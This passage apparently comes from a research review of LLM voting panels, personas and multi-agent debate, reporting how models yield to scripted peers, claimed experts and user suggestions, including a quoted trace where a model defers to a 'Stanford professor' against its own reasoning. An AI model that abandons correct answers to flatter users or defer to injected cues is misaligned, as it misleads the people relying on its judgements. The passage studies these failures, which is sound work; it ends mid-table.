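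In the main experiment, assigning roles improved accuracy about as much as asking one model repeatedly. Qwen 9B alone judged 186 of the 300 claims correctly. Asking it five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, raised this to 196. The score was 195 when the hearing's verdict, if it reached one, replaced the single judge's, and this used a similar amount of compute. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the hearing's errors more independent of the single judge's. With Qwen 27B in the other roles, the similarity between the hearing's errors and those of Qwen 27B as a single judge was 0.54 with a Gemma auditor and 0.43 with a Qwen 27B auditor, though the difference could be due to chance.

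The smaller Qwen auditor reduced the similarity to 0.34. Combining this hearing with the 27B judge produced the largest improvement, from 156 correct verdicts to 186, but that only matched the smaller model's score from a single call.

Li and Hai likewise found no clear evidence that models from the same family made more similar errors on items that voters should reject, after adjusting for the models' abilities and the task. Measured errors are therefore a better guide to choosing voters than company names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels of models selected for diversity with other panels of similar ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the difference was usually small. Per 100 questions, they gave 0.2 fewer wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,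 and 0.9 fewer on the academic test MMLU-Pro. On the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam they gave 4.3 fewer, but they also left 5.5 more questions unanswered and gave 1.2 fewer correct answers.

### How many votes a persona panel is worth

The measured correlations can be put on a common footing by calculating what five voters would be worth at each of them.

| Voters | Error correlation | Effective votes out of 5 | Limit for any number of voters |
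|---|---|---|---|
| Personas on Gemma 3 27B (Upravitelev and colleagues) | 0.52–0.62 | 1.4–1.6 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Personas on Qwen3 14B (Upravitelev and colleagues) | 0.37–0.41 | 1.9–2.0 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Advocate, expert and sceptic (*More Debate, Same Evidence*) | 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| One model, different prompts (Scarinci and colleagues) | 0.53 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Different models (Scarinci and colleagues) | 0.34 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
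| Different models (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The table leaves out gpt-oss-20b, whose personas were close to guessing. On the remaining evidence, a panel of five personas on one reasonably accurate model is worth about one and a half to two independent votes. Adding more personas of the same kind would bring the panel's worth to between one and a half and three.

Suppose each voter is right 80% of the time. Under the common-factor model, with an error correlation of 0.53, even a panel of unlimited size would be wrong about 17% of the time, compared with 20% for a single voter. With a correlation of 0.34, which Scarinci and colleagues found between different models, such a panel would be wrong about 13% of the time.

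The estimate for personas is rough because it comes from three studies with different tasks, one of which varied prompts more than personas. A panel with deliberately opposed roles could do better, as the sceptic did on two datasets, and a panel of three similar medical experts could do worse. None of the three studies had a user press a false claim on the voters, so the estimate only covers errors made without that pressure.

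The personas' own contribution to the one and a half to two votes is even less certain, because none of these studies reports how strongly errors correlate between repeated samples without personas on the same items. That contribution probably depends on the model. If a model nearly always repeats its answer, five samples without personas are worth little more than one vote, and personas could add perhaps half a vote. If its answers vary a lot from run to run, repeated sampling may already be worth as much as the persona panel.

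## What happens when every voter sees the same false claim?

The error correlations measured so far come from voters under no pressure. A false claim that reaches every voter may make their errors more correlated. It may also raise each voter's error rate, which alone can make the majority wrong even when voters err independently. Hu and Qu's experiment with six models labeling content as safe or unsafe is the most direct test of such a shared cue.

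### Six models and one message

The voters were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and none had a persona. They judged 200 items from each of six safety datasets. One of these, XSTest, contains both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound similar, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

Each model judged every item twice, first seeing only the item and then also seeing six lines from invented peers. In the main condition, each line had a name and the wrong label, as in "Ava: My current choice is A." In the control condition, all six peers abstained. The voters shared the cue but never saw each other's answers, so they voted independently. The panel labeled an item unsafe if at least four of the six voters did.

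| Condition | False alarms, average voter | False alarms, panel | Missed harmful items, average voter | Missed harmful items, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Peers give the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

One harmless item was "What's the best way to gut a fish?" All six models called it safe on their own but unsafe after reading the peers' lines.

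The behavior of the individual voters explains why the panel failed so completely on harmless items and so little on harmful ones. When the peers called a harmless item unsafe, five of the six voters nearly always labeled it unsafe. If those five always did, the sixth must have done so about a quarter of the time, since (5 × 100 + 25)/6 = 87.5. That sixth voter was almost certainly Qwen2.5-32B, which rarely followed the peers. One voter cannot block a majority in a panel of six, or in a panel of three, where at least two members come from the other five. When Hu and Qu averaged over all 20 possible panels of three, the false-alarm rate was still 99.6 to 100%, depending on the dataset.

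On harmful items, the average voter's miss rate rose by 13.9 points, or about 83 points summed over six voters. A single voter could account for nearly all of that by going from catching most harmful items to missing most of them. Qwen2.5-7B came close to doing so, while the miss rates of most other voters changed little. Because few voters shared this increase in misses, the vote suppressed it, but it enlarged the error that most voters shared.

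The panel's average miss rate rose only slightly, from 6.3% to 7.7%, because it rose on some datasets and fell on others. It rose from 3.2% to 11.8% on a set of everyday moral judgements and from 1.0% to 6.1% on toxic dialogue. On BeaverTails, a set of chatbot exchanges, it fell from 16.4% to 10.2%, although the peers were calling the harmful items safe.

### Which voters followed which push

Overall, the voters adopted 75.3% of pushes towards "unsafe" and 16.8% of pushes towards "safe", but the models differed greatly. Hu and Qu also tested a message from a single "senior reviewer", who claimed to have checked a harmful item carefully and found it safe.

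| Voter | Followed peers towards "unsafe" | Followed peers towards "safe" | Followed the senior reviewer towards "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 18.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% (24 cases) | 0% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5% | 17.2% | 32.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | no cases | 0% | 0% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The figures for peers come from three of the six datasets and include pushes towards the right label as well as the wrong one, while the figures for the senior reviewer come from all six and include only pushes towards the wrong label.

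The preference for "unsafe" is thus a property of this particular mix of voters. Six copies of Qwen2.5-7B would probably have followed the peers in both directions, and six copies of Qwen2.5-32B would mostly have resisted in both. Persona panels usually run on a single model, so the same row of the table describes all their voters before the personas are applied. Unless the personas change how a voter responds to the cue, the choice of model largely determines the result.

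Hu and Qu report no panel vote for the senior reviewer's message, but the individual rates in the table allow an estimate. Suppose all six voters first judged a harmful item correctly and then followed the senior reviewer independently at those rates. At least three would switch to "safe" on about 44% of such items, and three are enough because the panel's rule counts a tie as "safe". If a tie counted as "unsafe", the panel would miss only 8%. One confident sentence from a claimed superior could therefore mislead the panel much more than six ordinary peers did, but most of that effect would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

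### How strong the cue has to be

The effect appeared even when peers were not unanimous. On average, a single peer giving the wrong label raised the share of harmless items that voters switched to "unsafe" by about 12 points. Qwen2.5-7B switched on 6% of the items when no peer gave a label, 29% with one wrong peer, 52% with four and 91% with six. In a panel of voters like this one, four wrong peers would raise the yield rate to the point where a majority vote stops helping. The three voters tested still labeled every harmless item unsafe when the message was reworded as a neutral paraphrase or a tally of votes.

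A clear initial judgement did not protect the voters either. They switched to "unsafe" on 85.7% of the harmless items they had given the lowest possible harm score, compared with 65.0% of those they had scored higher. The comparison pools different models, and Mistral-7B both tended to give very low scores and followed nearly every push towards "unsafe", so the gap does not mean that clear cases are easier to flip.

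A panel is more likely to reject a false claim that reaches only some of its voters. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied how many agents received misinformation and found that, in a majority vote, the other agents outvoted a single misinformed one. Voting offers no such protection when the false claim is in the user's question, because every agent reads the question.

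Hu and Qu tested whether four commercial models from OpenAI behave the same way, using about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. They measured how often each model switched to "unsafe" after reading wrong answers from six peers.

| Model | BeaverTails | XSTest | Everyday moral judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 88% | 78% | 95% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 12% | 8% | 20% |
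| gpt-5.4-mini | 58% | 30% | 12% |

When peers abstained, the rates stayed below 10%, so being asked again does not explain these switches. The newest model, gpt-5.4-mini, was easier to sway than its predecessor on two of the three datasets. Its rates also ranged from below 50% to above it, depending on the dataset. Five independent voters with its rates would yield on about 65% of the BeaverTails items but only about 1% of the moral judgements, so a panel that passes a test on one kind of content may fail on another. The samples are small, and three of the four models are reduced versions of larger ones, so these results are only weak evidence about the strongest models available now.

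Asking the voters to reconsider helped only partly. After Qwen2.5-7B switched, an instruction to think independently restored 44% of its original verdicts. A reminder that it was accountable for its answer restored 28%, and a general instruction to be vigilant restored 19%. The ranking of the three prompts changed between datasets, so there is no strong reason to prefer one.

The experiment has other limits. The peers were scripted and could not respond to the voters. The voters were small models by current standards, five of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The six peers in the main condition were unanimous, though real colleagues would sometimes disagree.

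### Whether the peers matter at all

The comparison with abstaining peers could not separate the effect of a group of named people from the effect of a wrong answer printed six times, because the main message combined them. The same two researchers, Hu and Qu (2026), separated these effects in another experiment, reported in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They gave six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters questions from seven test sets. After a model had answered, they inserted six lines asserting a wrong option, varied who asserted it, and asked the question again.

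| Text inserted before the second answer | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer, from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, from named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Attributing the answer to ordinary people made it no more persuasive than printing it with no speaker. Attributing it to experts added 12.9 points, but that advantage shrank to 2.1 points in a smaller test where the models didn't see the answer options. So when models seem to defer to a group, they are mostly responding to the presence of an answer in the prompt.

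The false claim did not have to be repeated, either. In a separate test on two of the models, a single unattributed line flipped 91.6% of right answers, whereas a line from one named speaker flipped 51.3%. The text apparently had more effect when it looked like evidence. Six unattributed lines flipped 97.0% of right answers when shown without comment, and still flipped 52.0% when the researchers described them as an unrelated random string.

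Some of these changes probably occurred because added text can disrupt the models' answers regardless of what it says. When six unattributed lines stated the *right* answer, the models still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. The 66.5% figure counts every change away from the right answer, not only those where the models adopted the false claim.

A retrieved web page or a summary placed in every voter's prompt could sway a panel's voters as the six peers did, without looking like social pressure. Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference flipped 80.4% of right answers, about as many as the expert panel did. Giving more weight to confident voters probably wouldn't help, because the models that switched assigned their new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92.

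### When the claim comes from the user

The closest result for a user's claim comes from *MONICA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way to detect and suppress sycophancy while a model is reasoning. The researchers compared it with repeated sampling, among other methods, using five answers per question. They tested three reasoning models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, without personas, and added a cue naming a wrong option to each multiple-choice question.

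In one condition, the cue was a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer of the following question is B", or a similar claim attributed to a Stanford professor. The other three cues were false metadata containing an answer, a fake security alert revealing an answer, and computer code that accepted only the wrong option. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that changed to the cue's wrong answer after the five-sample vote, averaged over the three models.

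| Cue | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 3.4% | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| False metadata | 7.8% | 32.6% | 55.0% |
| Fake security alert | 8.6% | 44.6% | 54.5% |
| Code accepting the wrong option | 2.5% | 11.5% | 11.2% |

Even with voting, a bare suggestion from the user overturned more than a quarter of the right answers in science and moral scenarios. The models resisted much better in mathematics, perhaps because they could check an answer by working it out.

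Judging whether the vote helped requires the same figures for a single answer. Hu and colleagues give that comparison for only one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the moral scenarios, and they report accuracy under the cue instead of the yield rate.

| Cue | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, vote over five |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 38.1% | 42.0% |
| False metadata | 41.6% | 35.5% |
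| Fake security alert | 31.2% | 34.1% |
| Code accepting the wrong option | 46.3% | 44.5% |

Voting raised accuracy by 3.8 points when the cue was the user's suggestion, but average accuracy over all four cues was 39.3% for a single answer and 39.0% for the vote. The gain under the user's suggestion may be real, but one small model on one task is weak evidence. Accuracy also counts errors unrelated to the cue, so voting could have removed some of those without making the model harder to sway.

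A reasoning trace from Qwen3-4B, another of the three models, shows a kind of error that voting cannot remove. The question asked whether selling drugs in a prison was morally wrong, and the prompt said a Stanford professor favoured answer C, which excused it. The model repeatedly concluded that selling the drugs was wrong, but then wrote that "the professor might be wrong, but since they think C, I'll go with that". If the model defers to the professor on most attempts, a vote over five samples will only confirm the professor's answer.

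### Is a user different from any other source?

Most panel experiments use messages from peers, so it matters whether models treat a user's claim the same way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* with two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a textbook or several agreeing sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

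Credible sources swayed the models far more often than the user did, and the user had more influence than an unnamed third party. When the researchers described a source as having been right 20, 50 or 90% of the time, the models followed it more often as that figure increased. In another test, when a user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

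The 2026 study *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* also found more sycophancy towards claims framed as expert opinion than towards the user's own view. In that study, letting models reason before answering reduced sycophancy in most cases but introduced it in some others. Shapira and colleagues asked for only the letter of the answer, so their models might have resisted the false claim more if they had written out their reasoning.

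Users of a panel normally see only the final result, but hiding the individual ballots from them is unlikely to make the voters much more independent of the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would read their answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim had a similar effect in both conditions. The models had not simply ignored the instruction, because they could correctly say who would see the answer and used that information in a separate task where it affected their score. The result is evidence against the idea that sycophancy is mainly a bid for the user's approval, since a model seeking approval should give way less when the user cannot see its answer.

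The same study suggests that models that resist users more are also less open to correction. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 also rejected many useful corrections. Instructions to resist the user also reduced the influence of other sources, which the instructions did not mention.

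The researchers looked for a shared cause inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophancy towards users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and their general abilities barely changed, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using only claims from external sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples recovered 70 to 85% of that set, so sycophancy towards users and acceptance of claims from external sources appear to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

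User pressure and peer pressure are related, but a yield rate measured with one cannot be used for the other. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's test of Llama-3.1-8B, one added sentence changed whether the user or the peers were more persuasive. A user's assertion of a wrong answer flipped 44.0% of right answers, or 45.5% when the researchers matched the message's length to that of the peers' arguments. Arguments from three unnamed peers flipped 35.75%, but adding a closing line saying that all three agreed raised this to 81.0%.

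Hu and Qu's six peers were unanimous, so their panel's 100% false-alarm rate is probably higher than a user's claim alone would produce. Even if the rate were lower, voting might still not help much. If each of five voters had a 44% chance of accepting the user's claim on every question, the panel would accept it 39% of the time even if they decided independently, only five points less often than a single voter.

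### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put both a single model and a panel of personas that vote independently under the same pressure from a user. Hu and Qu's panel had no personas and no user, and the five votes in *MONICA* came from one model under one prompt.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gave agents personas and compared groups of them with the average of five personas working alone. But it measured accuracy when no user was pressing a false claim.

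Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, came closer in another respect by showing every agent the same misleading cue, a statement that most people preferred one of two answers. A judge chose the better answer, a critic challenged the choice, and the judge could then revise it. The judge made the final decision, so the agents did not vote. The researchers measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when they added the cue.

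With DeepSeek's R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B as both judge and critic, consistency on one test set fell from 72.8% for the judge alone to 68.5% after three rounds with the critic. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, it fell from 74.6% to 66.7% after one round. But when Llama-3.3-70B was the critic, the DeepSeek judge's consistency was 73.1%, about the same as when it worked alone. The measure also counts changes unrelated to the cue. Swapping the order of the two answers produced a similar drop, from 77.2% to 70.2%, so the exchange with the critic may have made the verdicts less stable in general.

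In another design from the same study, a further model read several judges' verdicts and then wrote its own. Ma and colleagues found this design more resistant to bias than a single judge, but it too involved no vote.

Hu and Qu's panel labelled a harmless item safe only if at least three of its six voters resisted the cue. Five of the six failed on nearly every item, so using personas to make the voters fail on different items would not have been enough. A sceptical persona might help a voter resist the cue, but perhaps not on every kind of question. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the sceptic's errors had a correlation of 0.29 with the advocate's on one dataset and 0.98 on another, so on the second dataset the two almost always failed together.

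Shah and colleagues found that most of their models agreed with users less when they had a persona, whatever its character, which gives some reason for optimism. But their users mostly stated opinions, and no one has tested in a panel whether a persona also makes a voter less likely to accept a false claim without making it reject a true one.

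## Does discussion before the vote make a panel easier to sway?

Agents with independent ballots vote without seeing one another's answers. Discussion adds at least one round in which each agent reads the other answers and may revise its own. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set out the usual procedure, known as multi-agent debate. In round 0, each agent i receives the question q and writes a response gᵢ⁰, consisting of an answer and its reasons. In every later round t, it receives the question again along with its own last response and everyone else's, and writes a new one:

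gᵢᵗ ~ lᵢ(q, {gⱼᵗ⁻¹ : j ≠ i}, gᵢᵗ⁻¹).

Here lᵢ is the agent's language model, and ~ means the response is one random draw from it. After the last round, the agents vote and the most common answer wins.

Suppose the pharmacist and the toxicologist first answer 4 grams and the family doctor answers 8. An immediate vote gives 4. If they discuss first, the doctor reads two arguments for 4 grams, while the pharmacist reads one argument for each dose. The panel can choose the wrong dose only if the pharmacist or the toxicologist switches to 8.

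Discussion changes a panel's result when agents leave the majority. If agents only moved towards the majority's answer, that answer would still win, by more votes. Leaving the majority helps if the majority was wrong and hurts if it was right, so a fair test counts the votes before and after discussion.

### The case for discussing first

Discussion lets agents show each other where they went wrong, while a vote records only their conclusions. An agent that notices a misplaced decimal point can point it out, and checking the correction is easier than finding the mistake. A lone agent with the right answer can then persuade the others, which it could never do by voting.

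*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of ending such a discussion. For each task, Llama 3 8B invented three expert personas and played all three. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted, for example with one vote each or by ranking the proposals. Under the three consensus rules, they worked on a shared solution until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed to it. The table compares the average scores with those of a single agent that reasoned step by step. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which often produced no decision.

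| Test | Single agent | Discussion, then vote | Discussion until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

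Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. The advice on reasoning rests on two of the three tests, since voting and consensus performed almost equally on StrategyQA. The comparison with a single agent also favors discussion, because the single agent answered once, while three agents talking for three rounds wrote nine responses before they voted. The experiment did not test a vote over nine separate answers.

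Their further tests on StrategyQA suggest that the discussion itself contributed little to accuracy. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as the agents talked for more rounds before voting, although it jumped at the tenth and last setting. Accuracy also tended to rise with more agents. In the standard procedure, the first agent drafted a solution and the others often just polished it. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average when every agent had to write its own draft first, and by 7.4 points when the agents also stopped conversing and saw only the solutions from the previous round.

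The agents' readiness to agree also explains why approval voting worked so badly. Under that rule, an agent may approve any number of solutions. The agents often approved all of them, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision.

### More right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct

Discussion can make a panel less accurate even if each wrong agent is more likely to be corrected than each right agent is to be misled. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time, independently, on questions with two possible answers. If they vote immediately, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Suppose instead that they discuss for one round before voting, and nobody switches answers if all three agree. If they disagree, each wrong agent switches with probability 30% and each right agent with probability 20%, independently. The majority is then right about 83.6% of the time.

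Discussion produces a right majority 43% of the time when one right agent faces two wrong ones, and destroys the right majority only 26% of the time when two right agents face one wrong one. The panel's accuracy still falls to 83.6%, because the voters split two to one in favour of the right answer on 38.4% of questions and two to one against it on only 9.6%. The more accurate the voters are before discussion, the more selective they have to be in changing their minds if discussion is not to lower the panel's accuracy.

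### Ten copies of one model

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested discussion in teams of ten agents without personas, with every agent in a team running the same model. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two difficult tests: GSM-Hard, which puts awkwardly large numbers into school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Hard, their name for a set of university-level multiple-choice questions. Each agent first answered alone. In each of two later rounds, it read the other nine agents' answers, shortened reasoning and stated confidence, and could then revise its own answer.

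Two control groups also revised their answers twice. In one, called self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the other, each agent read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote among ten agents, so the self-correction group was a panel without discussion, not a single model.

| Model and test | One call | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
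|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

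Discussion scored below self-correction in all six rows, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. It even scored below the unrelated reasoning in five of the six. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because every agent had to read nine other answers in each revision round.

On mathematics problems, Ministral agents sometimes lost a correct majority during discussion. On 100 of 300 attempts, the self-correcting team was right and the discussing team was wrong. In 56 of those 100, most of the discussing agents had the right answer before they read anyone else's, so an immediate vote would have been right.

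Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, with Qwen reaching the highest rate on multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure seems to count every agent whose answer matches the majority's, including those that held it all along. When the agents read about unrelated problems, the same measure came to about 25%, which is what chance would produce with four options. On those questions, an average of 87.2% of Qwen's agents already gave the most common answer before any discussion, and 90.1% did afterwards. The mathematics problems left more room for agents to converge, and agreement among Qwen's agents rose from 58.4% to 83.5% with discussion, compared with 73.0% with self-correction.

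The other figure is how often at least one agent had the right answer but the vote failed to pick it. When Ministral agents discussed mathematics problems, at least one had the right answer on 53.0% of attempts, but the team was right on only 20.7%, a loss of 32.3 points. Some loss of this kind occurs in any vote among agents that disagree. On the multiple-choice questions, all three models lost more without discussion. Llama lost 41.7 points with self-correction and 24.3 with discussion.

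On those multiple-choice questions, Qwen's agents gave up 12.9% of their right answers during discussion and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. About 60% of the answers were right, so the agents lost 0.6 × 12.9% = 7.7% of all answers and gained 0.4 × 18.9% = 7.6%. Discussion therefore didn't make the individual agents more accurate, contrary to Bertalanič and Fortuna, who conclude that it did and that the vote then cancelled the gain.

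Smaller follow-up tests on better models had mixed results. Teams of Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% on mathematics with discussion and 63.0% with self-correction, and no team changed its answer in the last round of discussion. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, benefited from discussion on multiple choice. Ten independent votes scored 86%, self-correction 87% and discussion 90%. The test had only 100 questions, so discussion beat self-correction by three questions.

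Bertalanič and Fortuna expect that giving a single model different personas would vary the style of its answers without making their errors more independent. They call this speculative, but it is consistent with the high error correlations between personas on the same model. Personas also reduced accuracy in the debates run by Ferreira and colleagues.

### Stronger and weaker models in one group

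Wynn and colleagues counted the votes before and after two rounds of discussion. Each group had three agents without personas, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. The table gives the vote's accuracy before and after discussion for five of the ten groups.

| Group | Common sense | Academic knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8% | 81.4 → 82.2% | 94.0 → 94.4% |
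| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4% | 65.0 → 68.0% | 88.4 → 92.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4% | 65.8 → 58.8% | 90.2 → 87.8% |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6% | 61.6 → 57.8% | 87.6 → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |

Across all ten groups, discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, because each figure comes from five samples of 100 questions. The falls of seven or eight points for the group of two Llamas and a Mistral are less likely to be due to chance. The group of three Llamas lost only about half as much, so a single weak agent, though outnumbered, can apparently lower a group's accuracy considerably once the others read its reasoning.

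A stronger agent sometimes improved the others' performance. A group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents gained 4.4 points on mathematics, where arguments are easiest to check. A group with two Mistral agents instead of the Llamas lost points on every test.

Agents most often gave up a right answer when no other agent shared it. In general, they changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would score a point only for being correct, but this did not reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them. This counts against the idea that agents yield only because nobody has told them to put accuracy before agreement.

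### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Personas might make discussion safer if they made agents less willing to give way. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony above its task in the debate. They had GPT-5-mini read the discussions and rate each agent from 0 (strong independent reasoning) to 100 (purely echoing the others). An agent's score is its average rating over all rounds and all the other agents.

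On common-sense questions, agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation is built in, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. Scores also tended to rise as discussion went on, and Yao and colleagues advise stopping after two or three rounds.

They then wrote eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" at level 1 to a "peacemaker" at level 8. The peacemaker's main goal is to please the other agents, even if its answers become less accurate. The troublemaker's name is misleading, since it is told to be accurate and honest even if that means disagreeing. If it does well, the reason may be the instruction to be accurate rather than a tendency to disagree.

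The worst groups usually consisted of very agreeable agents, called peacemakers. The best usually mixed peacemakers with troublemakers, which resist agreeing, perhaps because an agent that never gives way cannot be corrected. Among three agents answering common-sense questions, one peacemaker with two troublemakers did best. But when one Qwen agent debated one Llama agent on the same questions, two troublemakers did best.

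| Two agents, common-sense questions | Worst personas | Best personas | No personas | One Qwen call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 82.0% | 83.9% | 83.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen and Llama | 79.0% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

Even the best pair of personas did worse than a single call to Qwen. That pair's lead over a debate without personas was small and may be luck, because Yao and colleagues chose the pair from 45 or 81 combinations on the same questions that they used to score it.

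Groups of three are more informative about panels than pairs, because two agents cannot outvote each other. On MMLU-Pro, three Qwen agents without personas scored 72.1% after discussion, compared with 66.5% for one call. Yao and colleagues did not report how three Qwen agents scored when they voted without discussion, so the gain may have come from the extra votes.

### Why agents yield

Agents are sometimes right to yield, because another agent's answer is evidence. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, and two equally accurate agents disagree with it. If all three err independently, the other two are right with probability 0.128/(0.128 + 0.032) = 80%, so the agent should change its answer. If the other two always make the same mistakes as each other, they count as one opinion, and each side is equally likely to be right. Agents that share a model are much closer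 to the second case, so they should defer to each other less than independent experts would.

Agreement from a model's own family is usually weaker evidence than agreement from other models, but models seem to give it more weight. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers that all made the same mistake. The models gave up their own answer for the wrong one 16.4% of the time when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own family, and 6.9% of the time when they were labelled as GPT models.

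Training on human approval does not explain most of the yielding either. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models before and after assistant training and found the tendency to yield in both. In Qwen2.5-7B, the training reduced it. When the prompt presented the peers' arguments as the model's own earlier replies, the model yielded 92.0% of the time before training and 37.9% after.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also located where the peers' arguments take effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. They ran the model on a question alone and saved its internal state at each layer. Then they ran it again with three peers arguing for a wrong answer, replaced the state at one layer with the saved version, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

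The peers' arguments had lowered that probability by 0.76. Restoring the state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because the later layers took in the peers' arguments again. Restoring it at layer 14 recovered 0.29, and at layer 16 it recovered 0.67. Restoring it at any single layer from 18 onwards recovered about 97% of the loss. The arguments therefore changed the answer between layers 14 and 18. Within those layers, the change came from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its prompt.

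Kumarappan and Mujoo think that pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning rather than switching on a separate habit of agreeing. To test this, they reset the 100 internal features that pressure had changed most to their usual values. The probability of the asserted wrong answer fell by 21.9 points. Resetting only the features that pressure had weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, while resetting only those it had strengthened had almost no effect. Suppression may therefore explain how the model loses the right answer, but even with all 100 features reset, the probability of that answer rose by only 3.5 points. Most of the probability taken from the asserted answer went to other wrong options.

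An agent that yields may still hold information that contradicts its new answer. In three of the four models tested in *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), agents that had given in to three unanimous peers still clearly represented the unstated fact behind their original answer, such as the country in a question about its capital.

### What one dissenter can do

Kumarappan and Mujoo also replaced one of the three wrong peers with a peer that argued for the right answer. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B yielded, depending on where in the prompt the peers' messages appeared. No agent had a persona, and the peers' messages were scripted.

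| Where the messages appeared | Three wrong peers | Two wrong, one right with reasons | Two wrong, one right without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
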